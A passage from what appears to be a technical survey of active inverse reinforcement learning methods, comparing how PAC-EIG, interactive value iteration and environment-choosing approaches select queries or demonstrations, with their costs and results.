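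The bound is extremely loose. For a gridworld with 100 states, 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion demonstrations. In the experiments, a version of PAC-EIG reached this standard within 50 demonstrations.

### A rule that never leaves jail

Bajgar and colleagues show that an earlier rule from Kweon and colleagues (2023) can get stuck on a single useless state. The rule asks for a demonstration where the person's actions are hardest to predict. The test gridworld contains a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All five actions there are equally good, so the person picks among them at random.

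This gives the jail the highest possible entropy, ln 5 (about 1.61), at every step. A state where two actions are equally likely and the others are clearly bad has an entropy of only about 0.69. The rule therefore selects the jail for a demonstration. A demonstration there reveals nothing about the unknown rewards, so the entropy stays the same and the rule keeps choosing the jail indefinitely.

PAC-EIG gives the jail a score of zero because no action there can be better than any other. PAC-EIG and a related rule based on information about the reward itself both learned an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. The related rule's success suggests that the main problem was treating unpredictable behavior as a sign of missing knowledge.

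Targeting regret had a clearer advantage in a gridworld with 100 states and only two starting points. The best method there was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies each regret by how often the policy visits the state. It reached zero true regret within 50 single-step demonstrations. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as the reward-information rule and ActiveVaR, so most of the improvement came from weighting by visits. The formal guarantee covers only the plain version. When runs could start anywhere in a gridworld of 64 states, all three rules performed similarly.

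Choosing the question took almost no time. Sampling from the posterior took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per question on a single processor thread, and this is where PAC-EIG does its planning. Each sample must include the optimal Q-values for its reward. In the random gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues used a sampler that avoids most of this work by drawing Q-values first and converting them into rewards:

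$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

where s′ is the next state. If rewards can differ between actions, any set of Q-values is exactly optimal for the reward this formula gives, so these samples have no planner error. The conversion requires known transition probabilities, and the program still has to plan its final policy.

PAC-EIG does not need a separate set of candidate policies, but its posterior samples can still become too similar. If the current policy is optimal under every sample, the estimated information is zero everywhere. An overconfident posterior could cause this even with the roughly 500 samples used in the largest gridworld. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a faster approximation to the posterior but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions.

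### Asking questions inside the planner

Interactive value iteration issues a query only when the planner cannot continue without one. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly goes through all the states and picks the action with the highest estimated return in each. Weng and Zanuttini (2013) adapt it to unknown rewards in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* and prove that the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) reduce that number in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*.

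Each state and action has one of k reward levels. The program knows their order but not their values, except that it can set the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. Instead of a single return, it stores a list of how many rewards of each level it expects to collect, with later rewards discounted. It compares the lists v and v′ for two actions as follows:

1. If v has at least as many rewards as v′ at or above every level, choose v.
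2. Otherwise, use a linear program to check whether v is at least as good as v′ for every set of values that fits the answers so far. If so, choose v.
3. If neither list wins in this way, ask the person which they prefer and save the answer as a constraint.

Suppose there are three reward levels, with the lowest worth 0 and the highest worth 1. If the person prefers one lowest and one highest reward to two middle ones, the middle level must be worth at most 0.5. The program can then infer, without another query, that two of the highest rewards, worth 2, are better than three middle ones, worth at most 1.5.

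Such deductions settle nearly every comparison. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a precision of 0.001, value iteration takes roughly 135 passes. With 100 states and 5 actions, that is about 54,000 comparisons, but the original method used only about 80 questions.

Many of those questions are still unnecessary. Gilbert and colleagues first delay asking until the program has calculated all the lists, because one action may turn out to beat the rest. They then choose the question that divides 5,000 sampled rewards most evenly. Finally, they tolerate small errors in early passes, up to e^(−t) in pass t. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, with each column adding one change.

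| Problem | Original | Delayed questions | Most even split first | Early errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 300 states | 120 | 85 | 55 | 40 |
| Allocating servers, 90 states | 189 | 109 | 87 | 66 |
| Prompting people with dementia | 170 | 115 | 78 | 71 |

Waiting three passes before asking reduced the number of questions further, to about 25 on random problems with 50 states. But the program then had to keep several lists for each state, and the number of lists can grow very quickly. Delaying questions long enough therefore brings back the storage problem the method otherwise avoids.

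The method needs only one planning run in total. It considers every action in every state, so it has no candidate set that could lack the best policy or collapse. However, the planner needs the transition probabilities, and one wrong answer can distort all later comparisons. Some queries may also concern states that the final policy rarely visits, or two actions that are almost equally good. A permanent tolerance would avoid some of these queries but cause a small loss.

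The questions can also be difficult to answer. With a discount factor of 0.95, each of the two lists being compared can contain up to 20 rewards in total, spread in fractional amounts over ten levels.

### Choosing where a demonstration takes place

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environment for each demonstration instead of the starting state. They want a reward estimate that leads to good behavior in many environments, such as mazes with different walls. For each environment, the program calculates how strongly the best behavior there depends on each part of the reward. It then picks the environment that would add the most to what it has already learned.

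Most of the computing time goes into fitting the reward to the demonstrations, which requires planning in the environments used so far. The program reuses the resulting policies to choose the next environment, so this choice adds little planning. An earlier method by Buening and colleagues needs extra planning runs proportional to the number of environments times the number of rounds so far.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase that uses each environment in turn, the worst loss across the environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In tests with 100 mazes, a version that skipped this phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the initial phase caught up after about 60.

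The program often chose mazes where the person could not reach any goal. The person then moved at random, as in the jail, but here the person had other squares to move to, so the random movement showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

This method plans for one reward estimate at a time, so it does not depend on a varied set of sampled rewards. A poor estimate can still lead it to the wrong environment, which is why the proof needs the initial phase. The experiments used only environments small enough to solve exactly, so they do not show how planner error would affect the choice.

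The table compares the planning and the answers that each method needs.

| Method | Planner runs | What must be exact | Largest problem shown | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPS (Li and colleagues) | One per question, plus one per draw | The planner | 20,000 options, 6 reward parameters | A noisy rating |
| First boundary (Ye and colleagues) | At most d* + 1 in total | Transition probabilities, plans and answers | Proof for linear programs of any finite size | The exact difference in return between two policies |
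| PAC-EIG (Bajgar and colleagues) | Part of posterior sampling, plus a final run | Transition probabilities and the model of the person's mistakes | 100 states, 5 actions | A demonstration from a chosen state |
| Interactive value iteration (Gilbert and colleagues) | One in total | Transition probabilities, the order of rewards and answers | 630 states, 7 actions | A preference between two lists of rewards |
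| Choice of environment (Villin and colleagues) | Repeated runs in the environments used so far | Plans, in the proof and experiments | 100 mazes with 49 states each | A demonstration in a chosen environment |
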